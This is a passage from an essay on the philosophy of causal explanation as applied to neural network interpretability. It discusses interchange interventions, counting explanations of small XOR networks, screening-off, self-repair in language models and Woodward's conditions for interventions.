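The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore searched for such a map on a language task. A prompt introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model should answer "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers with the second name, B, for ABAB and the first name, A, for ABBA.

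The experiment used four models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with between 31 and 410 million parameters. Before training, the models' weights are random and they can't do the task. Yet with a powerful non-linear map, the algorithm reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on the untrained models of every size. Nearly every intervention mixes the activations of two different sentences, which presumably lets the map supply the answers that the model lacks. The two smallest models don't learn the task even with training. The algorithm still matched them after training, though less accurately than before.

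The results depended heavily on how powerful the map was. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored close to 100 per cent at every stage, including before training, and a map with four layers did nearly as well apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. A linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

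This suggests that linear maps are more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may be learning part of the task as well.

They also repeated the same-relation experiment. With linear maps, scores again dropped in the third layer, but with non-linear maps they were close to perfect in every layer. So the choice of map affects both whether a step seems to happen and where.

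One algorithm failed, scoring about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Its intermediate variable was the whole first object. The non-linear map was probably too small to store so many exceptions. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples instead of 1,280,000, it fitted more than 99 per cent of them.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Competing explanations can also come from sources other than a flexible map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, which is small enough for a computer to search a very large number of candidate explanations.

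The experiment tested two algorithms. The first computes "A or B" and "not both A and B", and outputs 1 if both results are true. The second computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either result is true.

| A, B | A or B | Not both | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
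| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first algorithm's intermediate steps distinguish the input 0, 0 from the input 1, 1. Méloux and colleagues searched for groups of units that could represent each algorithm's steps, and for ways of translating the units' activations into 0 or 1. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

They also tried the opposite strategy, which starts by looking for a circuit, meaning a part of the network that still gives the right answers without the rest. They found 85 perfect circuits and then looked for a logic gate to describe each unit. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. The number is so large because the same unit can be read as different gates. For example, if a unit's activation equals the number of inputs that are 1, we can read it as "or"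 by setting the threshold between 0 and 1, or as "and" by setting it between 1 and 2.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm in the network, which seems less troubling than two different algorithms. They also counted the 45,543 interpretations by a different standard from matching interchange interventions. But they tried only two algorithms on this network, and both passed the intervention test perfectly.

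As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Training a network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models also have to use the same units for many purposes, which may reduce the number of explanations for them too. But they are far larger, which may increase it. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes a handwritten 0 from a 1. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model to find out which effect is stronger.

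### An effect through an idle unit

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a way in which a search can go wrong even if it only rotates the axes. Consider a network with one input x, three hidden units and an output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and the information reaches it through h₃. The unit h₁ also records the input but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output, but it is always 0.

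Let x be 0 in the base and 1 in the source. Transferring h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and transfer the coordinate that lies halfway between h₁ and h₂, the difference of 1 in h₁ is shared between the two units, and both become 0.5. The output becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, as in the source run. Someone who saw only this result would conclude that the network sends x to the output through h₁ and h₂.

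Makelov and colleagues called such cases interpretability illusions. They argued that the explanation is unfaithful because it uses a direction that has no effect on the output. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine variable can also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore.

The earlier network that computes "and" shows that this is possible. Its answer depends only on h₁ + h₂, so raising one unit and lowering the other by the same amount does not change it. The network stores its first input by adding 0.94 to h₁ and 0.34 to h₂, and part of that change is of this kind, so it has no effect on the answer.

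According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also made the practical point in their reply that explanations found by distributed alignment search still let researchers predict and control a model. Méloux and colleagues think the two sides had different goals, and that stating the goal resolves the dispute.

I think this is only half right, since control doesn't settle the question of the route. -->

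## The view that explanation needs more than causes

Someone who had every arrow and function in a neural network's causal graph right might still explain its answers badly. The graph doesn't show what the person asking wants to know, what follows from mathematics alone, or what the network's internal states are about. It also starts from the finished weights, so it leaves out the training that produced them. Causal theorists have answers to each of these objections, though some are better than others.

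### Answering the person who asked

Van Fraassen holds that a why-question compares a fact with its alternatives. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "why Adam, rather than someone else?" or "why the apple, rather than some other food?"

The same applies to Alpaca's "No" when the amount is 9.50 dollars and the limits are 3.00 and 8.00. Alpaca answers "No" rather than "Yes" because the amount is above the upper limit, and "No" rather than "False" because the prompt's instructions were to answer "Yes" or "No". A causal theorist can easily accept this, since the contrast specifies which change in the output we are interested in, and the graph shows which interventions would produce it.

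However, fixing the contrast may still leave several causes. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which someone dies in a carriage accident. A physician cites multiple haemorrhage and a barrister cites the driver's negligence, while a carriage-builder blames a defective brake and a planner blames the tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen concludes that explanations have no common core, and that context determines what counts as relevant. Critics replied that, on this view, anything could explain anything in a suitable context.

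Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) argue instead, in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, that all four speakers describe parts of one causal model, and that the best part to mention depends on what the listener has to decide. The jury needs to hear about the driver, and the engineers need to hear about the brake. By one of van Fraassen's own criteria, an explanation is better if it screens off its rivals. That criterion favours the haemorrhage for every audience, because once we know about the haemorrhage, the driver's negligence no longer affects the probability of death.

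In their formal model, a listener is unsure which causal model is true and has to choose an action. "F because X" means that X is an actual cause of F, so roughly that F would not have happened without X, perhaps with some other facts changed. The model has four steps:

1. A literal listener discards every causal model in which the statement is false, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.
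2. He chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected reward). The higher β is, the more reliably he picks the better action.
3. The speaker knows the true causal model and tends to choose the statement that will earn him the most, minus the cost of producing and understanding it.
4. A pragmatic listener also asks why the speaker chose this statement over the others.

The goodness of an explanation is the pragmatic listener's expected reward after hearing it, minus his expected reward without it.

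For example, a thatched house catches fire during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether either can cause a fire. He thinks four possibilities are equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough. In fact, a fire needs both. Bob's own roof is also thatched. Replacing the thatch has a reward of 0, and keeping it has a reward of −1 if thatch can cause fires and 1 if it can't.

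Alice can say "because the roof was thatched" or "because there was a drought". Both are true, and each rules out one of the four possibilities. Keeping the roof has an expected reward of −1 after the first statement and (1 − 1 − 1) / 3, or about −0.33, after the second. The table shows the results with β = 1, ignoring the cost of speaking and assuming that Alice always makes the more useful statement.

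| Alice's explanation | Chance that a literal Bob replaces his roof | Chance that a pragmatic Bob replaces it | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| the thatch | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| the drought | 0.58 | 0.27 | −0.35 |

If Bob is a pragmatic listener, he reasons that Alice would have mentioned the thatch if it had mattered, so when she cites the drought, he concludes that his roof is safe. Her statement leaves him worse off than if she had said nothing, even though it is true.

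The example depends on Bob sometimes choosing badly. If a literal Bob always took the action with the higher expected reward, he would replace his roof whatever Alice said.

Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide. In that case, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener wants to pick the variable whose change would most often change the outcome. Suppose a tenth of houses have thatch and there is a drought half the time. If a fire needs both, changing the thatch makes a difference half the time and changing the drought only a tenth of the time, so Alice should mention the thatch. If either is enough, changing the thatch still makes a difference half the time, but changing the drought does so nine-tenths of the time, so she should mention the drought. Psychologists have found that people follow the same pattern, mentioning rare causes when an outcome needs several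 together and common causes when one is enough.

This concedes less to van Fraassen than it may seem to. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, reserve the name "thorough-going pragmatic theory" for the claim that explanations have a contextual element we can't remove by making the context explicit. Here we can make the context explicit by listing Bob's beliefs, actions and rewards. The causal model still determines which answers are true, and the facts about Bob determine which of them is best.

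### A task that no weights can solve

A single-layer perceptron is one of the simplest neural networks. It adds a constant b to the weighted sum of its inputs, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose somebody trains one with two inputs to compute exclusive or, and after a month it still gets at least one of the four possible inputs wrong. To get all four right, it would have to meet these conditions:

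- for input 0, 0 to give 0, b ≤ 0;
- for input 1, 0 to give 1, w₁ + b > 0;
- for input 0, 1 to give 1, w₂ + b > 0;
- for input 1, 1 to give 0, w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no weights satisfy all four conditions.

A full causal history of the month would list every adjustment to the weights and explain their final values, but it would not explain why every other run would have failed too.

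The proof resembles Euler's explanation of the bridges of Königsberg. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, gives a simpler case, in which a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children without cutting any. Lange accepts that the number of strawberries is a cause of her failure by Woodward's test, since she would have succeeded with 24. But he argues that the explanation works by showing that success was mathematically impossible, not by citing a cause. This is a stronger kind of impossibility than any causal law could produce.

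One might object that the explanation still relies on causal facts, such as that strawberries don't multiply when someone hands them out. Lange replies that the question already takes those facts for granted. If a bridge collapsed during a walk through Königsberg, the walk would no longer count as an attempt to cross that arrangement of bridges. Similarly, if an engineer added a hidden layer halfway through the month, she would no longer be training a single-layer perceptron.

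*Explanatory abstractions* (2016) replies to the strawberry example by arguing that the explanation also shows what the mother's failure depends on. She could have succeeded with two fewer strawberries or one more. We can answer similar what-if questions about the perceptron. Given the product x₁x₂ as a third input, it can compute "exclusive or" by checking whether x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5 is above zero. With the original two inputs, it could have learned "or" instead. An engineer can make either change, so these are ordinary interventions.

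But no intervention could make the four conditions consistent. In *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, Woodward (2018) explores ways of relaxing his theory to cover such cases. One is to keep the requirement that explanations answer what-if questions, but drop the requirement that the answers be about interventions. Another is to allow generalisations that hold for mathematical reasons. He also considers explanations that tell us what is irrelevant. The perceptron proof fits this description well, because it shows that the starting weights, the order of the examples and the length of training made no difference to the failure.

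This concession seems right. A causal graph with an arrow from the network's design to its success or failure would let us predict correctly, but we need the proof to understand why the prediction holds for every setting of the weights. Woodward and Ross point out that if some explanations aren't causal, a better theory of causation is only part of a theory of explanation.

Lange distinguishes facts that have mathematical explanations from related facts that don't. Biologists have suggested that some cicadas have life cycles of a prime number of years because this helps them avoid predators with cycles of their own. A predator with a four-year cycle could meet every generation of a 12-year cicada, but would meet a 13-year cicada only once every 52 years. Arithmetic explains why the prime cycle reduces these meetings, but the explanation of why cicadas have prime cycles is causal because it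 depends on natural selection. Similarly, mathematics explains why a network needs more than a single layer to compute exclusive or, but not why a particular larger network learned to do it.

### Mistakes and good reasons

People describe reasoning in terms of what it is about and whether it is right. In 2023 Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a state R inside a system represents a property P for a given task. Geiger, Harding and Icard summarise them:

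- Information: R carries information about P.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible for R to misrepresent P.

In the circuit for the same-relation task, B₂ is 1 when the second pair of objects match. Suppose these objects are faces, and P is the property of having the same expression. B₂ carries information about P because, when the circuit runs normally, B₂ is 1 exactly when P holds, and the circuit uses B₂ to compute the answer. If both faces are smiling and we set B₂ to 0, B₂ misrepresents them as different, and the answer is wrong.

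The causal role of B₂ within the circuit can't by itself determine what B₂ represents. If the inputs stood for arrows instead of faces, the same gate with the same connections would represent whether the arrows point in the same direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and use causal roles to assign meanings to the steps between them. A causal theorist could extend the graph back to the faces or arrows themselves.

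Mistakes are harder to account for. Suppose a network implements the circuit except that it treats the second pair 0, 1 as matching, so it gives the wrong answer for 4 of the 16 possible inputs. We would like to say that these errors occur because the network mistook a mismatch for a match. But we could also write a second circuit, in which the second comparison outputs 0 only for the pair 1, 0. This circuit predicts all 16 of the network's answers, while the original predicts only 12. If the best explanation is the one that best predicts the network's behaviour, then the network's state correctly represents "any pair except 1, 0", and we can't explain the errors by saying that it mistook a mismatch for a match.

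Extending the graph to the outside world doesn't help, because the pair 0, 1 is one of the state's causes. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on sometimes preferring a less accurate algorithm, and they suggest two reasons to prefer one. First, the original circuit is simpler, and simpler algorithms may predict better in general. Second, a larger system might treat the wrong answers as errors and correct them, which would move the network towards the original circuit. The second reason is itself causal, but it applies only while something is still correcting the network.

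*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition. It argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so a test for representation need not mention error. If this is right, a causal graph may be enough to show that a network represents something, but we would still need a standard outside the graph to say that the network misrepresents it.

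A similar problem arises when we ask whether a cause was also a good reason. Suppose the weather program receives a low reading on two days and prints 0.74 on both. The barometer is working on Monday, but by Tuesday somebody has jammed its needle at "low". The program's computation graph is the same on both days, and the reading causes the forecast in the same way. But the reading is good evidence of a storm on Monday and no evidence on Tuesday.

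The causal theorist can point to the domain graph, where Tuesday's reading is the result of do(B = low) and the probability of a storm is 0.5. Comparing the two graphs reveals the mismatch between the forecast and the world. Whether this makes the forecast unreasonable depends on the standard we apply. By one standard the program did well on both days, because it made the best use of the only input it had. By another, Tuesday's forecast had no good reason behind it. The graphs provide the facts for applying either standard, but no arrow tells us which to use. (Whether the reasons a language model writes down are the ones that produced its answer is a different question, and a causal one.)

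### How the network came to compute this way

In the network with two barometers, the forecast depends on the first barometer and ignores the second. Its computation graph shows this but doesn't explain it, since the barometers always agree and the network could have used either. For an explanation we need a second causal graph, which describes training:

training data, objective, starting weights → trained weights → forecast ← today's readings

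The objective is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Here the variables on the left describe the whole training run, and an intervention means changing one of them and retraining the network.

We can see how this works in a simplified version of the network whose forecast is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with the readings coded as before. Storms come exactly when the first barometer reads low, and the network should output 1 for a storm and 0 otherwise. We train it by gradient descent on the squared error, using small steps.

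If the barometers always agree, the error depends only on w₁ + w₂. Each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its starting value. If the second barometer sometimes sticks at "normal" before a storm, the network must give all the weight to the first to be right every day.

| Starting weights | Training data | Objective | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
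| 0, 0 | barometers always agree | squared error | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | barometers always agree | squared error | 1, 0 |
| 0, 0 | second barometer sometimes sticks | squared error | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | barometers always agree | squared error plus a small penalty on squared weights | both just under 0.5 |

The second and third rows end with identical networks, so no intervention on their activations could distinguish them. But they ignore the second barometer for different reasons. In the second row, the cause is the starting weights, and training from 0, 0 would have given equal weights. In the third, the cause is the faulty days in the data, and removing those days would also have given equal weights.

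This explanation shows that a graph of the trained network is enough to answer only some of the causal questions about it. Because the explanation is entirely causal, it doesn't show that explanation needs more than causes. The training graph is also much harder to test. Researchers can rerun a network in moments with one activation changed, but retraining a large language model on different data is expensive, and separating the effect of the data from that of the starting weights may take several runs. Watching a mechanism appear during training is cheaper, but it shows only when the mechanism arose, not which data or which part of the objective produced it.

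For some purposes we don't need the history. The trained weights screen it off from the forecast, so the identical networks in the second and third rows will give the same forecast for any pair of readings. They will also change in the same way if we train them further on the same data. To predict that change, we need to know both the current weights and how training adjusts them. Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that explaining a network's later behaviour requires knowing how it learns.

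## Does screening-off hold inside a neural network?

Pressure screens off the barometer reading from the storm, because once we know the pressure, the reading gives no further information about the storm. If steps inside a network screened off the prompt from the answer in the same way, we could find the step that an answer depended on without intervening on anything. We would look for an activation that, once known, makes the prompt uninformative about the answer.

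The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out his common-cause principle in *The Direction of Time* (1956). According to the principle, if two events happen together more often than chance would produce, and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause that raises the probability of each. Both the presence and the absence of this cause screen the two events off from each other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives Reichenbach's example of two leading actors in a travelling troupe. Each is ill on 17 per cent of nights. Both are ill on 7.3 per cent of nights, although independent illnesses would coincide on only 2.9 per cent. The actors eat at the same restaurants, and the food is tainted one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on other nights. Given whether the food is tainted, the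 two illnesses are independent.

The causal Markov condition implies a version of the common cause principle that allows for several common causes, so a genuine counterexample to that version would also refute the condition.

### Bread prices, bricks and entangled particles

Elliott Sober argues in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (2001) that two quantities that both keep rising will be correlated even if they are causally unconnected. In his example, years with high sea levels in Venice tend to be years with high bread prices in Britain. One reply is that the common cause principle is about probabilities, which we can't estimate from yearly figures that depend heavily on the previous year's. Sober thinks such replies fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the reply about probabilities may exclude too much, since an actor who is ill today is also more likely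 to be ill tomorrow.

Sober's example violates the assumption that the records are independent draws from a stable distribution. The same problem can arise with a neural network if someone records two activations at successive steps of training and both rise. Running a finished network on independently chosen prompts avoids it.

Wesley Salmon's counterexamples, called interactive forks, violate a different assumption, that chance acts separately on each effect once the cause is fixed. Suppose a 2 kg brick falls and splits at a point that nothing earlier determined. One piece weighs 1.2 kg exactly when the other weighs 0.8 kg, and no fact about the fall screens off one weight from the other. A program can behave similarly if it draws a random number r and sends r to one part and 1 − r to another. But the program stores r before using it, so adding r to the graph restores screening-off.

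Measurements on two entangled quantum particles can be correlated even when no signal could travel between them in time. No common cause can explain these correlations if we assume that the cause is independent of the experimenters' choices and that, given the cause, the result at one end doesn't depend on which measurement someone makes at the other. This problem doesn't arise for the activations in an ordinary computer, which are classical numbers that we can read and copy without disturbing them.

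### What a complete state screens off

The Markov condition holds whenever each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of each other. A network without randomness meets this requirement trivially if we treat the whole prompt as one variable. If we treat each word as a separate variable, the requirement may not hold, because the words are correlated through the person who chose them, and that person isn't in the graph.

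Screening-off is uninformative for a single run. For one fixed prompt, every activation has one value with probability 1, so any two activations are independent, even if they are directly connected. Testing for independence therefore requires many prompts, and the results depend on the choice of prompts as well as on the network.

Across many prompts, the complete state of the network at a given depth screens off everything earlier from everything later. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total at every token position, and later layers read only those totals. The full set of totals after layer 20, for example, therefore determines the rest of the computation. The total at the last position alone isn't enough, because later layers can also read from the other positions.

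A single named feature usually screens off much less, because other information bypasses it. Lindsey and colleagues found a route from "Dallas" to "Austin" through "Texas", but also a weaker one that avoids "Texas". Among prompts that activate "Texas" equally, knowing whether the prompt mentions Dallas may therefore still help us predict the answer. (The same question arises about the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers.)

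A feature can also fail to screen off because its label is too coarse. Suppose a weather network computes a probability of low pressure, and we record only whether it is above 0.5. Prompts that produce probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 both count as "low pressure" but may lead to different forecasts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even if a many-valued cause screens off its effects, a coarser version of it usually won't.

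### Independence without noise

Variables without noise also have independences that ordinary d-separation misses. To find them, we start with a set Z of known variables and work out which others it fixes. Z fixes a noiseless variable if all of that variable's direct causes are in Z or already fixed. A chain or fork is then blocked if its middle variable is in Z or fixed by Z. The rule for colliders stays the same.

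For example, suppose a program computes a storm probability from a barometer reading and then makes two random forecasts, each saying "storm" with that probability. The graph is

reading → storm probability → first forecast, second forecast

with an arrow from the probability to each forecast. By the ordinary rules, knowing the reading doesn't block the path between the forecasts. But a low reading fixes the probability at 0.74, so the forecasts are independent, and both say "storm" with probability 0.74 × 0.74, or about 0.55. If the program had added random error to the probability, one forecast of "storm" would suggest that the error was upwards, and would make the other more likely.

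These extra independences violate faithfulness, and they occur throughout a neural network because the prompt fixes every activation. Once we know the prompt, no activation gives us any information about another. A program that relies on faithfulness would therefore infer that no layer affects the next.

We can't recover the order of the layers from screening-off either. Different prompts almost always produce different activations in a transformer, so the activations at layer 30 normally identify the prompt, and therefore the activations at layers 10 and 20. Layer 30 then screens off layer 10 from layer 20, although it comes after both. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius made a similar objection to Reichenbach in 1990, arguing that in a deterministic system where different states never merge, any earlier event that screens off two others has a later counterpart that also screens them off.

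### Two paths that cancel

Faithfulness can also fail because causal paths cancel. Let X be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

M₁ = X, M₂ = −X, Y = M₁ + M₂ + noise

where the noise averages zero and is independent of X. The two paths from X to Y cancel, so Y consists only of noise. The table shows the average of Y under several interventions.

| Intervention | Average Y when X = 1 | Average Y when X = −1 |
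|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| do(M₁ = 0) | −1 | 1 |
| do(M₂ = 0) | 1 | −1 |
| do(M₁ = 0) and do(M₂ = 0) | 0 | 0 |

Without an intervention, Y is independent of X, M₁ and M₂, although all three are its causes. Intervening on X alone doesn't reveal this, because X has no total effect on Y. Conditioning on M₁ doesn't reveal it either. In the runs where M₁ is 1, M₂ is always −1, and Y is still only noise. To see M₁'s effect on Y, we have to set M₁ without changing M₂.

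Since training tunes a network's parameters, whether such cancellation happens in trained networks is an empirical question.

### Later layers that make up the loss

Researchers found something close to cancellation in language models. When they removed parts of a model to see what those parts did, a procedure called ablation, the model's answer often changed much less than they expected, because later parts changed their contributions to compensate. This is usually called self-repair.

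In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with seven billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They removed one layer's attention output, which carries information between token positions, and measured the model's score for its preferred next word. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Some of this recovery came from later attention layers that contributed more, and the rest came from other layers that normally lower the preferred word's score and now lowered it less.

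In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, from several families of models and tested them on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later changes have restored 0.3. They found this self-repair in many later layers, but it was rarely complete, varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes overcorrected.

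Part of the self-repair came from normalisation, which rescales the running total before the model computes its scores. Removing a head tends to make the total smaller, so rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimated very roughly that this rescaling made up for 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They doubted that self-repair as a whole had a single mechanism.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also reports compensation among the attention scores of five small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair of one head grew steadily as researchers trained the model further on a single task, then changed abruptly. This result is preliminary and covers only one head, but it suggests that training can strengthen compensation, which is a reason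 not to treat compensation as an accident of the parameters.

In the most detailed example, GPT-2 Small reads that Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to someone, and should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

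Gong and colleagues also prove that, while the main heads are working, a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant part in its activation, its local influence on the output and the effect of removing it alone. They therefore measure how much the effect of removing a head grows once the main heads are gone. This score ranked a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. On twelve tests covering four mechanisms, the score agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

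Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backups wait for something to fail. They studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters judging whether statements are true. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied this signal by a dose λ, which is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 when it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later unit supported the correct verdict, and fitted the line

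contribution = own + γλ

A negative slope γ means that the unit always counteracts the signal. Suppose a unit contributes 0.5 on its own and has a slope of −1.5. It contributes −1 in normal operation and 0.5 when the signal is neutral, so it appears to compensate for the lost signal even though its rule hasn't changed. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variation.

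This is the structure of the cancellation example, with a main path and an opposing one that both start from the same signal. Gong and colleagues' results partly fit it too, because their backup heads already contributed in the intact model and gradually contributed more as the researchers removed more of the main heads. But Ahmad and colleagues tested one task at one token position, and chose units whose outputs favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The proportion with negative slopes may be quite different for other tasks, positions or units.

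None of these studies found that compensation is generally exact, so the perfect independence in the cancellation example is an extreme case. Partial cancellation still makes effects hard to detect. If compensation removes 70 per cent of an effect, detecting the remaining 30 per cent against the same noise takes about eleven times as many prompts as detecting the full effect.

### Reading a feature and using it

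A probe that reads X from M₁ in the cancellation example is always right, even though the output doesn't respond to X. Even if an activation also predicts the answer, this may be only because the prompt affects both:

activation ← prompt → answer

The activation is then like the barometer reading. We can't rule this out by holding the prompt fixed and looking for a remaining correlation, because the activation no longer varies.

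A readable label can be misleading about what a unit does. Ahmad and colleagues labelled units by the words their output favours and suppresses, which they worked out from the network's weights rather than with a probe. Some units with clear "true" or "false" labels had no measurable effect on the verdict, and others worked against the correct verdict.

A failure of screening-off can still count against a proposed explanation. Suppose someone claims that Alpaca's answer about a price depends on the prompt only through the results of its two limit checks. Then among prompts with the same two results, the exact amount shouldn't help us predict the answer. If it does, some information bypasses the checks, or the description of them is too coarse. We can test this using only records of ordinary runs.

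Passing the screening-off test is much weaker evidence. In the network with two barometers that always agree, the second hidden unit screens off both readings from the forecast, even though the network never uses that unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* likewise warns that something can satisfy all of Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause.

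Intervening on the second unit alone reveals the mistake, because the forecast doesn't change. But in a larger network, an unchanged output doesn't prove that a unit is unused, because later parts may have compensated for the change. We can check for that by holding the later parts at their original values and changing the unit again.

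## What counts as an intervention on a neural network?

Overwriting one activation and rerunning the network resembles an ideal experiment, because the rest of the code stays the same and both runs can start from the same prompt. Researchers still have to choose a value to write in, and they often want to change something larger than one activation, such as the network's estimate of the air pressure. The conclusions they can draw depend on exactly what they changed.

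### Woodward's four conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives Woodward's conditions for an intervention I on X that tests whether X causes Y:

1. I alone determines X, which no longer responds to its usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route that bypasses X is also a cause of I.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

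A drug trial breaks the second condition if patients recover because someone is treating them, regardless of what is in the pill. An experimenter who sets a barometer's needle according to the air pressure breaks the third, so the needle will still predict storms.

Overwriting an activation meets the first condition, but adding a fixed amount to it does not, because earlier layers still influence its value. Comparing two runs on the same prompt satisfies the third and fourth conditions. Self-repair does not violate the conditions, because the later components that compensate lie on the path from the changed unit to the answer.

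The second condition is harder to meet when X is a meaningful variable. Suppose we want to change a network's estimate of the pressure, so we transfer a layer's activations from another prompt that reports a low reading. If that prompt is also in Turkish, the transfer carries information about both the reading and the language. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, points out that medical researchers usually give a control group something that resembles the treatment and compare the results, rather than look for a purer way of giving the drug.

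We can do the same here by also transferring activations from a Turkish prompt that reports the original reading, as a control. If the first transfer raises the pressure estimate by 0.6 and the forecast by 0.54, and the control transfer raises the forecast by 0.06, the estimate's own effect on the forecast is (0.54 − 0.06) / 0.6 = 0.8 per unit. This assumes that the two effects add up, which is often false in a neural network.

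### A rack bolted to a lever

The do-operator relies on modularity, the assumption that we can replace the mechanism behind one variable without disturbing the others. Cartwright argues that a related assumption, that every effect has some cause of its own, is false of many ordinary machines. One of her examples is a toaster whose lever moves the rack and also breaks the circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing in a working toaster moves the rack without the lever. She also imagines a device that works only in a vacuum and is sealed so that nobody can affect one step of its mechanism without affecting all the others. It would be odd to conclude from this that its steps don't cause one another.

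Daniel Hausman had suggested that a fuller list of causes would include separate causes for each effect, and the bolt looks like one of these. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what makes this the toaster we are asking about, not one of the causes at work in it. She also sees no reason why a suitable replacement must always be possible in Pearl's version of modularity, where we replace the law itself, though that version is not her main target.

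Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defended the link between causation and manipulation. They argued that the causal Markov condition is implicit in the view that we can use causes to manipulate their effects, so rejecting the condition means rejecting that view. After further criticism from Cartwright, Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, accepted that their argument had gaps and restated it. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replied that the proof is invalid. She added that its premise is only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain test, not that causes always give us a way to manipulate their effects.

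Someone who can only choose a neural network's inputs may be unable to change its parts separately, as with the toaster. In the network whose two barometers always agree, no input from the data changes one hidden unit without changing the other. But someone with access to the code can overwrite either unit and leave every other function as it was, which is all that Pearl's version of modularity requires. Modularity therefore holds for activations because of how computers run networks, whether or not it holds elsewhere.

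Changing one weight in a transformer alters many mechanisms at once, because the model applies the same weights at every token position.

### Zero, average or another input

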